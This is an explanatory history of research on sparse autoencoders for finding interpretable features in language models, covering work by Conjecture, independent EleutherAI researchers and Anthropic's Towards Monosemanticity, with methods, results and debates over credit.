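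Sharkey later regretted giving the figure, because many people had read too much into it despite the warnings. Leaving out the number, or all of the language model results, might have avoided the misunderstanding. Sharkey also came to strongly suspect that the autoencoders had not trained for long enough. This is plausible, because the training runs used about 15 million vectors per layer, roughly 0.2% of the number Bricken and colleagues would use. With so little training, spare directions may not have had time to die.

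*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) gives a reason this would have been easy to miss. On a small transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, the autoencoder's reconstruction error settled within 20 passes through the data, but the MMCS kept rising for more than 1,000. Stopping training when the error stops falling can therefore leave the directions far from stable. Sharkey and colleagues had listed this possibility in December 2022. The comparison is indirect, since the later autoencoders kept a fixed number of the largest coefficients instead of using the L1 penalty.

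The same study also weakens the case for choosing a dictionary's size by agreement, because dictionaries of very different sizes agreed about equally well after enough training. These dictionaries were trained on Pythia-410M, a larger relative of the model used in the shrinkage tests, and ranged from 1.3 to 10 times the effective number of dimensions of the activations. All of them eventually scored between 4.3 and 4.7 times the level expected by chance, and an earlier apparent threshold in size disappeared.

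### The April 2023 update

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge next used a much smaller language model. *Minor sparse coding update* presents this work from January and February 2023 in a short set of slides, posted at the end of April. The model still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions instead of 256, and each MLP layer had 64 neurons. They also made the artificial data harder, with eight times as many features as dimensions, and let the features' frequencies fall off as a power law.

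This time the plots for the artificial data and the language model looked much more alike, which the authors took as a sign that undertraining had caused most of the earlier mismatch. They no longer based their estimate on the flat stretches in the loss, and very tentatively put the number of features in the layer at 512 to 1,024, or 8 to 16 per neuron. The December report had given a lower bound of 100 per neuron. The two models differ so much in size that the new estimate does not refute the old one, but it removed much of the reason to expect the method to need an impossible amount of computation.

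The slides also describe what individual directions respond to, which the December report had not done for its language model. In a random sample of 31, some are easy to name. One responds to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another to Greek letters, and another to the first 9 in years such as 1985. Others are clearly mixed, such as one that responds to both "parking" and "Im". Judging by Sharkey and colleagues' short labels, 19 of the 31 have a single recognisable meaning, 11 are mixed or doubtful, and one may be dead. This is consistent with their estimate of roughly 600 easily labelled features in the layer.

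This was the group's first evidence that the method finds readable features in a language model, though a very small one. It did not show that the method works better than reading individual neurons, some of which also have a clear meaning. The slides list a comparison with neurons and random directions as future work, along with automated labels and experiments that silence or swap features inside the model.

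Other people would have to do much of that work. In June 2023, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* replicated the artificial-data experiment with open code. By then, the report's three authors had all left Conjecture, and the original code was still proprietary.

### The dispute over quick publication

That same month, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They considered most of its public research low quality and thought that all of it together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. In their view, the company published isolated observations without building on them or testing them properly, which made it harder for others to pick out reliable results. They recommended that Conjecture introduce internal peer review. They mentioned sparse autoencoders only briefly, and their detailed objections were to other posts.

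A commenter replied that early publication lets others criticise and use results sooner. The commenter also knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work, including that on sparse coding. The critics were glad to hear this but answered that a fair assessment should count a laboratory's failures as well as its successes. Conjecture's leadership called the critics' assessment a hit piece but agreed that the company's research output had been weak.

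Sharkey returned to the argument after *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues, and a parallel paper by a group Sharkey supervised had both been published. Sharkey thought the policy of publishing quick, scrappy results was partly vindicated because two teams had been able to explore complementary directions at the same time. Sharkey also thought some of the criticism had been undue, because some of the benefits take a long time to appear.

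One success cannot show that the policy was good overall, because the critics objected to the whole body of work. Anthropic's later paper is also weaker support than it seems, because an Anthropic researcher had commented under the December report that the company was already working on very similar things. The follow-up project that Sharkey supervised is better evidence that publishing early helped someone.

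The two halves of the report also support different sides of the dispute. The artificial-data result held up when others repeated it, and waiting for usable language model results would have delayed it until at least February 2023. The language model results were not ready, and the number people remembered from them probably came from too little training. Conjecture could have published only the first half in December, which would have given other researchers almost everything they needed to start.

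## Independent tests on real language models in 2023

Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs Smith, Robert Huben and Aidan Ewart extended the method from artificial data to language models that anyone could download. They worked through EleutherAI, the open research group behind the Pythia models, and posted results as they went in June and July 2023. Their first post was a replication on artificial data, which added open code but no new finding.

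### A small transformer

About two weeks later, Cunningham reported in *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* that the group had also reproduced the results of the April slides. The group trained its own transformer, with 32 numbers per token in the residual stream and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. It was a poor language model, with a perplexity of about 170, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 170 equally likely tokens.

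The December report had compared dictionaries by their average similarity. Cunningham looked at the individual scores and found two groups. Some directions had a nearly identical counterpart in a larger dictionary. The others scored around 0.25 to 0.4, about the same as random directions in a simulation by Huben. Most directions in a dictionary of 512 belonged to the first group. A dictionary of 2,048 had more directions in the first group, but most belonged to the second, and many of those were never active. A falling average therefore did not mean that the method had stopped finding features. The December dictionaries may also have contained a stable group despite their low averages.

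The evidence on undertraining was mixed. With more training, the average similarity rose only slowly, but the number of directions scoring above 0.9 rose significantly. Cunningham also checked whether the stable directions were single neurons or small groups of them. Each was effectively spread over about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction. This was surprising because some accounts of superposition, including the one in *Toy Models*, predict that each feature will use only a few neurons.

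### Features in Pythia-70M

In July, Smith moved on to Pythia-70M, a model that EleutherAI had trained for general research. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* describes a dictionary for one of the model's MLP layers, which has 2,048 neurons. Smith again counted a feature as real if two separately trained dictionaries agreed on it.

Smith closely examined one feature that activates on the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but not on the one that closes it. The strongest examples can make a feature look more specific than it is, so Smith also sampled weaker activations and found a very weak one on "$ 100 billion tariff". To test whether the feature was partly about money, Smith put each token in the model's vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 tokens lowered the activation, and the ones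 that lowered it most tended to be about money. Between 3 and 80 neurons contributed to the feature, depending on the threshold for counting a contribution, so the dictionary had found a feature that doesn't correspond to any single neuron.

The figure of 600 is less well supported than this example. Smith looked through only the 70 directions with the highest agreement, for about two minutes each, so the total depends mostly on the agreement test. Most of the low-agreement directions that Smith tried to check were dead. Dictionaries trained later on more data contained meaningful features that their counterparts lacked, so the test can also reject real features. When Smith read off which next tokens the LaTeX direction should promote, the results were nonsense.

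That last problem largely disappeared in the residual stream. In *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, Smith reported more than 3,000 features and said that removing one had a strong and intuitive effect on the model's predictions. Most features represented a single word or a few related ones, such as "not" and "'t". Others responded to German text, Stack Exchange's question-and-answer format, or words in titles. Removing the title feature lowered the log-probability of a capitalised "Of" by 4, making the word about 55 times less likely.

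Smith tested whether the dictionary was only recovering the word embeddings, which enter the residual stream at the start and which academics had been taking apart since 2015. The test was to delete earlier words and see whether a feature changed. For a feature that marks last names, deleting the first name removed about half of the activation, so the model must have combined information from several words. One reader was particularly impressed by a feature for the word after "and", because an embedding could not contain it. Another thought it might simply record that the previous word was "and", which is simple but still something the model has to compute. Smith had written the post quickly and had not yet compared the features with any alternative.

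### Scoring features automatically

Individual examples could not show whether the dictionary directions were easier to interpret than the neurons, so the group needed a score that it could apply to hundreds of directions. OpenAI had published one in May, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 described what a neuron responds to, and the score measured how well that description predicted the neuron's activity. Cunningham applied the same procedure to dictionary directions.

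The procedure records the direction's activation on every token of 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescales the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 is given five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations and writes a description. GPT-3.5 then receives only the description and predicts the activation on each token of ten new fragments. Five of these come from the strongest, and five are chosen at random from fragments in which the direction is active on at least one token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. The weaker GPT-3.5 makes the predictions because scoring needs the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI did not make available for GPT-4.

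A low score can result from a poor description. One direction in Pythia-70M activated on the signs for pounds, euros and dollars. GPT-4 described it as responding to the dollar sign, and that description scored 0.38. Cunningham remarked in *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* that a description covering other currencies would probably have scored higher.

The July comparison covered one MLP layer and one point in the residual stream, with 40 to 150 directions per method. In the MLP layer, dictionary features scored higher than neurons and random directions. Part of the advantage might have come from the encoder's offsets, which remove noise by filtering out weak activations. To test this, Cunningham removed the offsets from the features, and they still scored clearly higher. He also added similar offsets to random directions, which did not noticeably improve their scores.

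In the residual stream, the dictionary features scored no higher than the ordinary coordinates. Cunningham argued that the score was misleading here. Suppose a coordinate stays near 8 throughout any passage full of numbers and near 1 everywhere else. The description "numeric text" then predicts which fragments are high and which are low, so the correlation over all ten fragments is close to 1, even if the description explains none of the variation within a fragment. When Cunningham scored the strong fragments and the random ones separately, the dictionary features scored higher on both. The explanation is convincing, but Cunningham found it only after the main measure had given a disappointing result, so it needed a fresh test.

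### The September paper

The fresh test came in the paper by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, whose other authors were Smith, Huben and Lee Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They studied Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 numbers per token, and the larger Pythia-410M. Their autoencoder computes

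a = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀa

Each row of M is a dictionary direction of length one, and Mᵀ is the same matrix with its rows turned into columns. The autoencoder therefore uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild the activation. This arrangement, called tying the weights, halves the memory the autoencoder needs and avoids the question of whether the encoder's or the decoder's direction represents the feature. The loss is the standard one, without the division by dictionary size that had caused problems in December.

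The triangle example already had tied weights, since the rows of its encoder were the three directions. Its offsets were zero, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that trained offsets were in practice always negative. With offsets of −0.5, the activation x = (2, 0) gives coefficients of 1.5, 0 and 0. The negative offsets filter out weak interference, but they also lower the real feature's coefficient, here from 2 to 1.5.

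Each autoencoder trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, making one to three passes through them. A run took less than an hour on one A40, a graphics card for data centres. For the main comparison, the researchers trained dictionaries of 1,024 directions for longer, with ten passes. Such a dictionary has about half a million weights, less than 1% of the number in Pythia-70M. At this scale, the worry about computation raised in December was clearly unfounded. Nobody yet knew how much computation a complete dictionary would need, because nobody knew how large it would have to be.

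The sign that the December report had called loss stickiness did not appear either. As Cunningham and colleagues raised the penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bump or bend to mark the right setting. They took this as some evidence that there may be no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts. If so, the number of features in a layer, which the earlier reports had tried to estimate, may not have one true value.

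### The comparison with other directions

For each layer of Pythia-70M, Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 dictionary features against 150 directions from each of four alternatives: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values depart as far as possible from a bell curve. ICA scored best of the four alternatives, and it should suit this problem fairly well. Interference from many unrelated features adds up to roughly a bell curve, so a direction that carries a real feature should stand out by having a few unusually large values.

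The dictionary features scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, on the same combined measure that had shown no advantage in July. Better training is a likely reason, since Cunningham had suspected that the July dictionaries were trained poorly. The lead shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well in layer 4, and the dictionary features were barely better than the alternatives in layer 5, the last.

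Dictionaries with high average scores also contained some weak features. The first five features in the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object" and the third as words beginning with "w".

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the lead shrinks because features in later layers are more complex and are often easier to explain by what they make the model predict, whereas GPT-4 was given only the text that activated them. This is plausible, but the autoencoders may also have worked less well in later layers, and the scores can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

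They ruled out some simpler explanations for the dictionary features' lead in the early layers. A dictionary feature is active only beyond its threshold, while a PCA direction is active on half of all possible inputs, which might make it harder to describe. They therefore let only a fixed number of PCA or ICA directions be active at once, equal to the average for a dictionary. This limit removed at most a small part of the difference. Scoring on random fragments alone lowered all the scores but left the dictionary features ahead, especially in the early layers. The comparison with ICA remains somewhat uneven because ICA converged slowly and ran on only about 4 million vectors. Cunningham later estimated that the dictionaries had 10 to 50 times as much data. More data could have improved ICA, though it cannot learn more directions than the vectors have dimensions.

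Dictionaries with fewer directions than the residual stream has dimensions got interpretability scores similar to those of larger dictionaries, so a high score alone does not show that the model has more features than dimensions. The larger dictionaries are preferable because they reconstructed the activations better, and the paper's claim to have resolved superposition also depends on those reconstruction results.

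Others soon questioned the score. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited OpenAI's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, including the top 0.6% of neurons, with discouraging results. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders can score about as well on a transformer with random weights, which has learned nothing, as on a trained one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) fixed either the autoencoder's directions or its pattern of activity at random values. These restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

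The later results are consistent with the 2023 measurements, in which plain random directions did much worse than the autoencoder's features. The later baselines were harder to beat because they kept part of the autoencoder's structure. But the later results do mean that the 2023 scores are good evidence that people can describe the features, but weak evidence that the language model uses them.

### Testing what the features do

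Finding out which features a model uses requires changing them and watching the output. Yun and colleagues had not done this with their BERT dictionary. Cunningham and colleagues did it first with indirect object identification, a standard test of how a model keeps track of names. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent an email to", the model should predict "Anna".

Suppose that a second, corrupted version of the sentence has different names, so that the model no longer predicts "Anna". Activation patching runs the model on the corrupted sentence and replaces part of its internal activity with values from the original. If "Anna" comes back, the replaced part carried the information. Cunningham and colleagues replaced individual dictionary features in the residual stream at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, halfway through the network. Writing x̄ and āⱼ for the activation and coefficients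 on the corrupted sentence, and aⱼ for the coefficients on the original one, the edited activation is

x′ = x̄ + the sum of (aⱼ − āⱼ)dⱼ over the chosen features

They looked for the smallest sufficient set of features. An automated procedure removed features one at a time until removing another would have changed the result by more than a chosen threshold. They measured the result as the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and those on the original sentence.

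Editing very few features restored most of the behaviour, and dictionaries trained with a larger penalty needed fewer. PCA directions were less precise. But the dictionaries could never restore the original predictions completely. Under the formula, editing every feature replaces the whole reconstruction of the corrupted activation with that of the original, but whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct stays corrupted. A larger penalty improves precision but also makes this remainder bigger. PCA leaves no remainder once it uses all its directions.

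This is the paper's best evidence that the directions affect the model's behavior, but it covers only one narrow task. Cunningham and colleagues expected similar results on other tasks because they had trained the dictionary without reference to this one, but said confirming this would take more work. Korznikov and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here too, because partly random autoencoders did about as well as trained ones in their causal editing test, scoring 0.73 and 0.72 respectively.

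The paper also looks at two features in Pythia-70M in more detail. One activates almost only on apostrophes, though its weaker activations include some other punctuation. Removing it from the residual stream mainly makes the model less likely to predict "s" as the next token, which fits a feature that helps to write possessives and words like "let's". Other apostrophe features respond to contexts such as "I'll" and "don't". For comparison, the researchers examined the residual stream coordinate that best represented apostrophes and found that it stood for different things at different strengths.

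The researchers looked for an apostrophe feature by checking which directions were most active on an apostrophe in a test sentence. The first direction mostly tracked a single coordinate with unusually large values, and the second responded to the apostrophe in names like "O'Brien", so they chose the third. This example shows that clean features exist, but because the researchers picked it from several candidates, it is little evidence of how common such features are.

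The other case study begins with a last-layer feature that promotes closing parentheses. Cunningham and colleagues took 20 passages that activated it strongly. They removed each feature in the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and measured how much the parenthesis feature weakened. They repeated this for the most important features, layer by layer, to build a tree of causes. The earlier features activated where a parenthesis was likely to close, such as after a date or an acronym. The automated scores had shown almost no advantage in the last layer, so the example supports the suggestion that features there are better understood through their output. An attempt to find such connections from the model's weights alone produced nothing meaningful.

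### What the dictionaries missed

A list of features can be readable and still leave out much of the information the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by replacing the residual stream activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, which raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. That is a large loss from approximating a single layer, and explaining the whole model would require approximating several. The researchers concluded that the dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer.

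The results for MLP layers were worse. Many of the features the group found there were more interpretable than neurons, but many others were dead. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active often enough to score, which leaves fewer living features than neurons. Only the early layers had few dead features. Elsewhere, many features died even without the penalty. The researchers attributed this to the MLP's activation function, which leaves large regions of the activation space empty. A direction pointing into one of these regions is hardly ever active and is hard for training to move out. Separate encoder and decoder weights kept more features alive, and the group planned to restart dead ones during training. In the residual stream, with good settings, dictionaries could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before any died.

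*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, the group's own summary of the paper, says that they had not found all the features. In a preliminary result on GPT-2 Small, with an autoencoder trained to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations, perplexity rose by only 2.6. The group thought this gap was small for four months' work by three main researchers, but did not yet know whether better training would close it or whether the model represents some things in a form other than directions.

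### Whether the independents opened the route

The paper strongly supports the claim that the December report was enough for other people to build on. Cunningham and colleagues name that report as their motivation, and starting from it, a small group with donated computing time had a working demonstration on a public language model within about four months of work. Cunningham and colleagues posted the paper on 15 September 2023, 19 days before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Smith's posts on Pythia-70M were earlier still. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, published the paper with the names reordered, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). So whatever Anthropic did, outsiders who wanted to use sparse autoencoders on a language model could have started from public code and a cheap, documented procedure.

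Cunningham and colleagues have a narrower claim to credit relative to the academics, because Yun and colleagues had already learned a dictionary for a transformer, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their own approach as similar. They added a way to find the coefficients with much less computation, a comparison with other methods over many features, and experiments that changed the model's activity. Their paper cites none of the older work on word embeddings, including the sparse autoencoder in *SPINE*. When a commenter listed seven academic papers on sparsity in neural networks, one of the group admitted to having seen almost none of them, and the October revision cites three. Those papers are about building or training networks to be sparse, so they do not affect the group's claim to have been early in taking apart an existing model this way.

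The paper offers much less support for the idea that Anthropic depended on this route. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Huben wrote that both teams had followed the December report, but did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic, and believed that each team had been pleasantly surprised to learn of the other's work. Bricken and colleagues call the group's work a parallel investigation. They also credit Sharkey and colleagues with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches. This concedes that Sharkey and colleagues saw the method's promise first, but by their account Anthropic was also already exploring it before the Pythia results existed.

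## Anthropic's own route to sparse autoencoders

*Toy Models of Superposition* listed three remedies for superposition, and Anthropic's interpretability team spent the next year trying them. According to the parallel-discovery view, the team chose sparse autoencoders because its own experiments had ruled out one remedy and exposed problems with the usual form of another. The evidence is mostly the team's own account, in Bricken and colleagues' October 2023 paper and the informal updates the team posted along the way.

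### Models without superposition

The team had hoped to build a language model without superposition. Researchers could have learned a lot by reading such a model's neurons directly, even if it performed too badly for practical use. Bricken and colleagues recount that earlier attempts had given mixed results. Anthropic had designed an activation function called SoLU that made more neurons interpretable, but apparently made others less so. Adam Jermyn and colleagues had trained toy networks that could reach the same loss with polysemantic or monosemantic neurons, which suggested that a change in training might be enough to select the monosemantic version. On more realistic tasks, the two versions no longer seemed to reach the same loss.

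Brian Chen, a member of the team, trained models so sparse that typically only one neuron fired at a time. These models could not spread a feature over a combination of neurons, so they had no superposition, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain why with a one-neuron model. Four equally common features, A, B, C and D, never occur together, and each determines the next token. The neuron is either on or off, so the model can make only two different predictions. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

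Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases, the model has to spread its prediction over three tokens, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off. The loss is then ln 2, or about 0.7, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

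This result depends on the loss function. If the loss were the squared error of the model's predicted probabilities instead, it would be exactly 0.5 for both arrangements. An autoencoder trains on squared error, so the team did not expect the same problem to reappear inside the dictionary.

The example also depends on the features being equally common. If A made up 70% of the cases and the others 10% each, a neuron reserved for A would give a loss of about 0.33, compared with 0.44 for a neuron shared by A and B. The example therefore proves that polysemantic neurons can be the better choice even without superposition, though they are not always. Bricken and colleagues concluded more broadly that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic, so the team gave up on this remedy. Their conclusion relies on Chen's trained models, which the paper describes only briefly.

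### From classic dictionary learning to the autoencoder

In January 2023 the Anthropic team was still working mainly on theory, and Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) extended the toy models to networks that overfit small datasets. By May its main approach was dictionary learning. The team wrote in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* that quick experiments on real models had been interesting but often inconclusive, and that it was building the infrastructure for a large, systematic test. It hoped either to find superposition in real models or to get strong evidence against this way of looking for it.

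The dictionary learning results in that update come from artificial data and address how many directions to look for, a question Sharkey and colleagues had also struggled with. The team proposed choosing the dictionary that gives the simplest description of the activations, measured by the information needed to write down both the directions and the coefficients. A larger dictionary takes more information to write down, but it can make the coefficients sparser, which reduces the information required to write them down. On artificial data in 32 dimensions, a plot of reconstruction error against total information changed direction, or "bounced", when the dictionary had the true number of features. These dictionaries also had the best MMCS. A bounce in real data would have been significant evidence that the model had a definite set of features to find.

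These experiments used a classic alternating algorithm. The team had mixed feelings about sparse autoencoders. They seemed less likely to recover features that the model itself cannot use, but the team had found them more fragile and more sensitive to their training settings. Five months after the December report, Anthropic had not settled on a method and was comparing the options in its own experiments. This fits a parallel programme, but by May the two efforts were no longer independent. In the update, Anthropic cites the December report, thanks its authors for their comments, and describes the sparse autoencoder as the setup they had explored. Anthropic also recommends Yun and colleagues' 2021 paper for the features they had found in a transformer, so it knew that paper at least five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*.

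Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* contained no dictionary learning results, but it listed what the team eventually hoped to find inside language models, including planning, deliberate lying and a model's knowledge of its own training. Chris Olah, who guided the research, recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that in mid-2023 superposition would have come first on a list of the field's open problems.

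By October the team had chosen the sparse autoencoder. Standard dictionary learning required a lot of computation, and the team worried that iterative solvers might be too strong. Bricken and colleagues report that it also overfit significantly, meaning it fit accidents of the training data. The usual remedy is more data, and the sparse autoencoder was the method that could easily use more. The team had also found ways to make the sparse autoencoder less fragile.

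The team also had its own expertise in sparse coding. In the doctoral thesis *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) describes several years of research on sparsity in brains and artificial networks, and thanks Olshausen for helping to arrange a research visit to a theoretical neuroscience institute at Berkeley. This background makes it more plausible that Anthropic would have tried sparse autoencoders without a prompt from Conjecture, and it ties the team more closely to the older academic tradition than a list of citations would show.

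### Training on 8 billion activations

*Towards Monosemanticity* studies a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 neurons. Such a small model probably has fewer features to find, and the team could train it on 100 billion tokens with little compute, in the hope that long training would give cleaner features. The features' effects are also easy to trace, because the only step after the MLP turns the residual stream into scores for the next token. Each feature therefore raises or lowers those scores by an amount roughly proportional to its strength.

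The team ran 40 million passages through the model and kept the MLP activations for 250 tokens of each, which gave a pool of 10 billion vectors. Each autoencoder trained on just over 8 billion of them without seeing any twice. The researchers thought more data made the features sharper, and found that repeating data hurt. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features to 131,072, or 256 for every neuron. The researchers focused on one with 4,096.

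Their autoencoder differs from the basic version in subtracting the decoder's constant, b′, before encoding:

a = ReLU(E(x − b′) + b)

The decoder adds b′ back, so this is equivalent to moving the origin to b′. The team added it after finding that autoencoders without it did not produce the bounces on toy problems.

Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, the team let the encoder and decoder learn different directions, which helps the encoder separate similar features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the first is present, at strength 1. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder (tied weights) and has no offsets, it returns 1 for the first feature and 0.8 for the second, which is absent. If its rows are (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) instead, it returns 1 and 0, because each row is at right angles to the other feature's direction. Bricken and colleagues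 saw this pattern in their trained autoencoders: when features had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions tilted away from each other. In the example, each encoder row has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to its feature's decoder direction. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the paper on another one-layer model, found a median similarity of 0.5.

Dead features were the other big problem, because training has almost no way to bring them back. The team restarted them, which it called resampling. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, it looked for features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activations. It then measured the autoencoder's loss on a random sample of 819,200 activations and drew one for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss.

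The team scaled the drawn activation to length one and used it as the dead feature's new direction in the decoder. They gave the encoder the same direction at a fifth of the average length for living features and set its offset to zero, so that the restarted feature would fire only weakly at first and disturb the others as little as possible. They also reset the optimiser's running averages for those weights. Bricken had found in earlier work that outdated averages keep changing inactive neurons and can cause sudden jumps when a neuron becomes active again.

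Resampling reduced the loss and produced more features that people could probably interpret, although each restart caused a spike in the loss. In the main dictionary, 168 of the 4,096 features never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired less than once in a million tokens, and almost none of these rare features made sense. The team considered the rare features a by-product of autoencoder training and left both groups out of its later measurements, which therefore describe 89% of the dictionary. In Nanda's replication, more than half of the features were similarly rare, and nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, which Nanda could not interpret.

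### The Arabic-script feature

For their case studies, Bricken and colleagues chose features that respond to contexts a simple program can recognise. One responds to the script used for Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, which a program can identify from character codes. They could therefore check the feature against 40 million tokens rather than a few dozen examples.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. That share is only 25% when the feature is barely active, and rises to 98% at activations above 5. The strong activations matter most because they change the model's predictions most, but the weak ones leave some doubt about whether the feature's direction is exactly right.

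The feature also misses some Arabic text. In the samples the researchers inspected, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another Arabic feature did. Over the 40 million tokens, the feature's activations correlated at 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script.

Nobody would have found this feature by looking at individual neurons. Only one neuron had any Arabic among the 20 examples that activated it most strongly, and only one of those examples contained Arabic. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature, and the three largest contributions are negative. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

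To see whether the model uses the feature, the researchers removed it. They ran the model up to the MLP layer, subtracted the feature's direction times its coefficient from the activation, and let the model finish. In one short passage, this made every token in Arabic script harder to predict and a full stop easier to predict. In the reverse test, which they called pinning, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model wrote Arabic script instead of the additional numbers it would normally write.

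These tests are stronger evidence than the examples that activate the feature, because the autoencoder is trained only on the model's activations, not its output. If a direction it learned also changes the model's predictions in the expected way, the match is unlikely to be an artifact of the autoencoder. Cunningham and colleagues had run similar tests on a larger model, but examined individual features in less detail.

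The other three case studies cover Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and two symbols. The features' correlations with their matching programs were 0.55, 0.8 and 0.38, respectively. The researchers attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the program, which also counts hexadecimal strings, although these have a feature of their own. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked all four case studies. A feature for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to check, because nobody can write a short program that recognises such text.

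Features can also activate one another through the text the model generates. In the 512-feature dictionary, one feature fires on words in capitals and another on underscores. Each raises the probability of tokens that activate the other, so together they can produce variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A set of four features does something similar for HTML. These features work together because they reflect patterns that occur together in text. The model did not learn them to work together, since it only predicted existing text during training.

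### The typical feature

Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each could score up to 14 points, based on how confident Jermyn was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the tokens the feature promoted. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, since the strongest alone can be misleading. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means Jermyn could not even guess at an explanation for the typical neuron.

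Bricken and colleagues then used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to describe features and predict their activations, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. Claude did significantly better on features than on neurons. In a further test, Claude used only the description to predict which tokens the feature would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is useful because a description could accurately summarize the text that activates a feature without explaining how the feature affects the model's output.

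All of this concerns the features that the dictionary found. To estimate how much it had missed, the researchers replaced the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured the loss of the language model. They compared the increase with the damage from removing the MLP layer altogether:

share recovered = (loss without the MLP − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss without the MLP − original loss)

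If removing the layer raised the loss from 3 to 4, for example, and using the reconstruction instead gave 3.21, the reconstruction would have recovered 79% of the increase. The main dictionary recovered that share, and the largest one, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

Both figures slightly overstate how well the method works. A model with its only MLP layer removed is an easy baseline to beat, and the team found that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could reach similarly high percentages. The last few percent may also need far more features than the first 79%, if much of what the model has learned is in a long tail of rare features. And the reconstruction includes features that nobody can interpret, so people must understand a smaller share than the dictionary recovers.

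### A second model and a shuffled one

The researchers trained two transformers, identical except for their random starting weights, and learned a dictionary for each. For every feature in the main dictionary, they looked for the feature in the other model with the most similar activations on the same text. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way. Part of the difference may be due to the number of possible matches, since there were 4,096 features but only 512 neurons.

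The Arabic feature had a counterpart whose activations correlated with its own at 0.91, although the two features' direct effects on the vocabulary had a correlation of only 0.23. Bricken and colleagues think this is because most of a feature's small effects on unrelated tokens are interference. An extreme case is a pair of features that fire on an abbreviation of the journal name *PLOS ONE* and promote the full stop after it. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the vocabulary are negatively correlated, because the full stop is the only token on which those effects strongly agree. When the researchers measured effects only on the tokens that actually came next, features with similar activations usually helped predict the same tokens.

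Both models had learned from the same text, so agreement between them cannot show that the features belong to the models. The dictionaries might reflect patterns in the text that would survive almost any processing. To test this, the team randomly shuffled the numbers within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices, which kept the weights' values but removed the structure that training had produced. The team then learned a dictionary from the shuffled model's activations.

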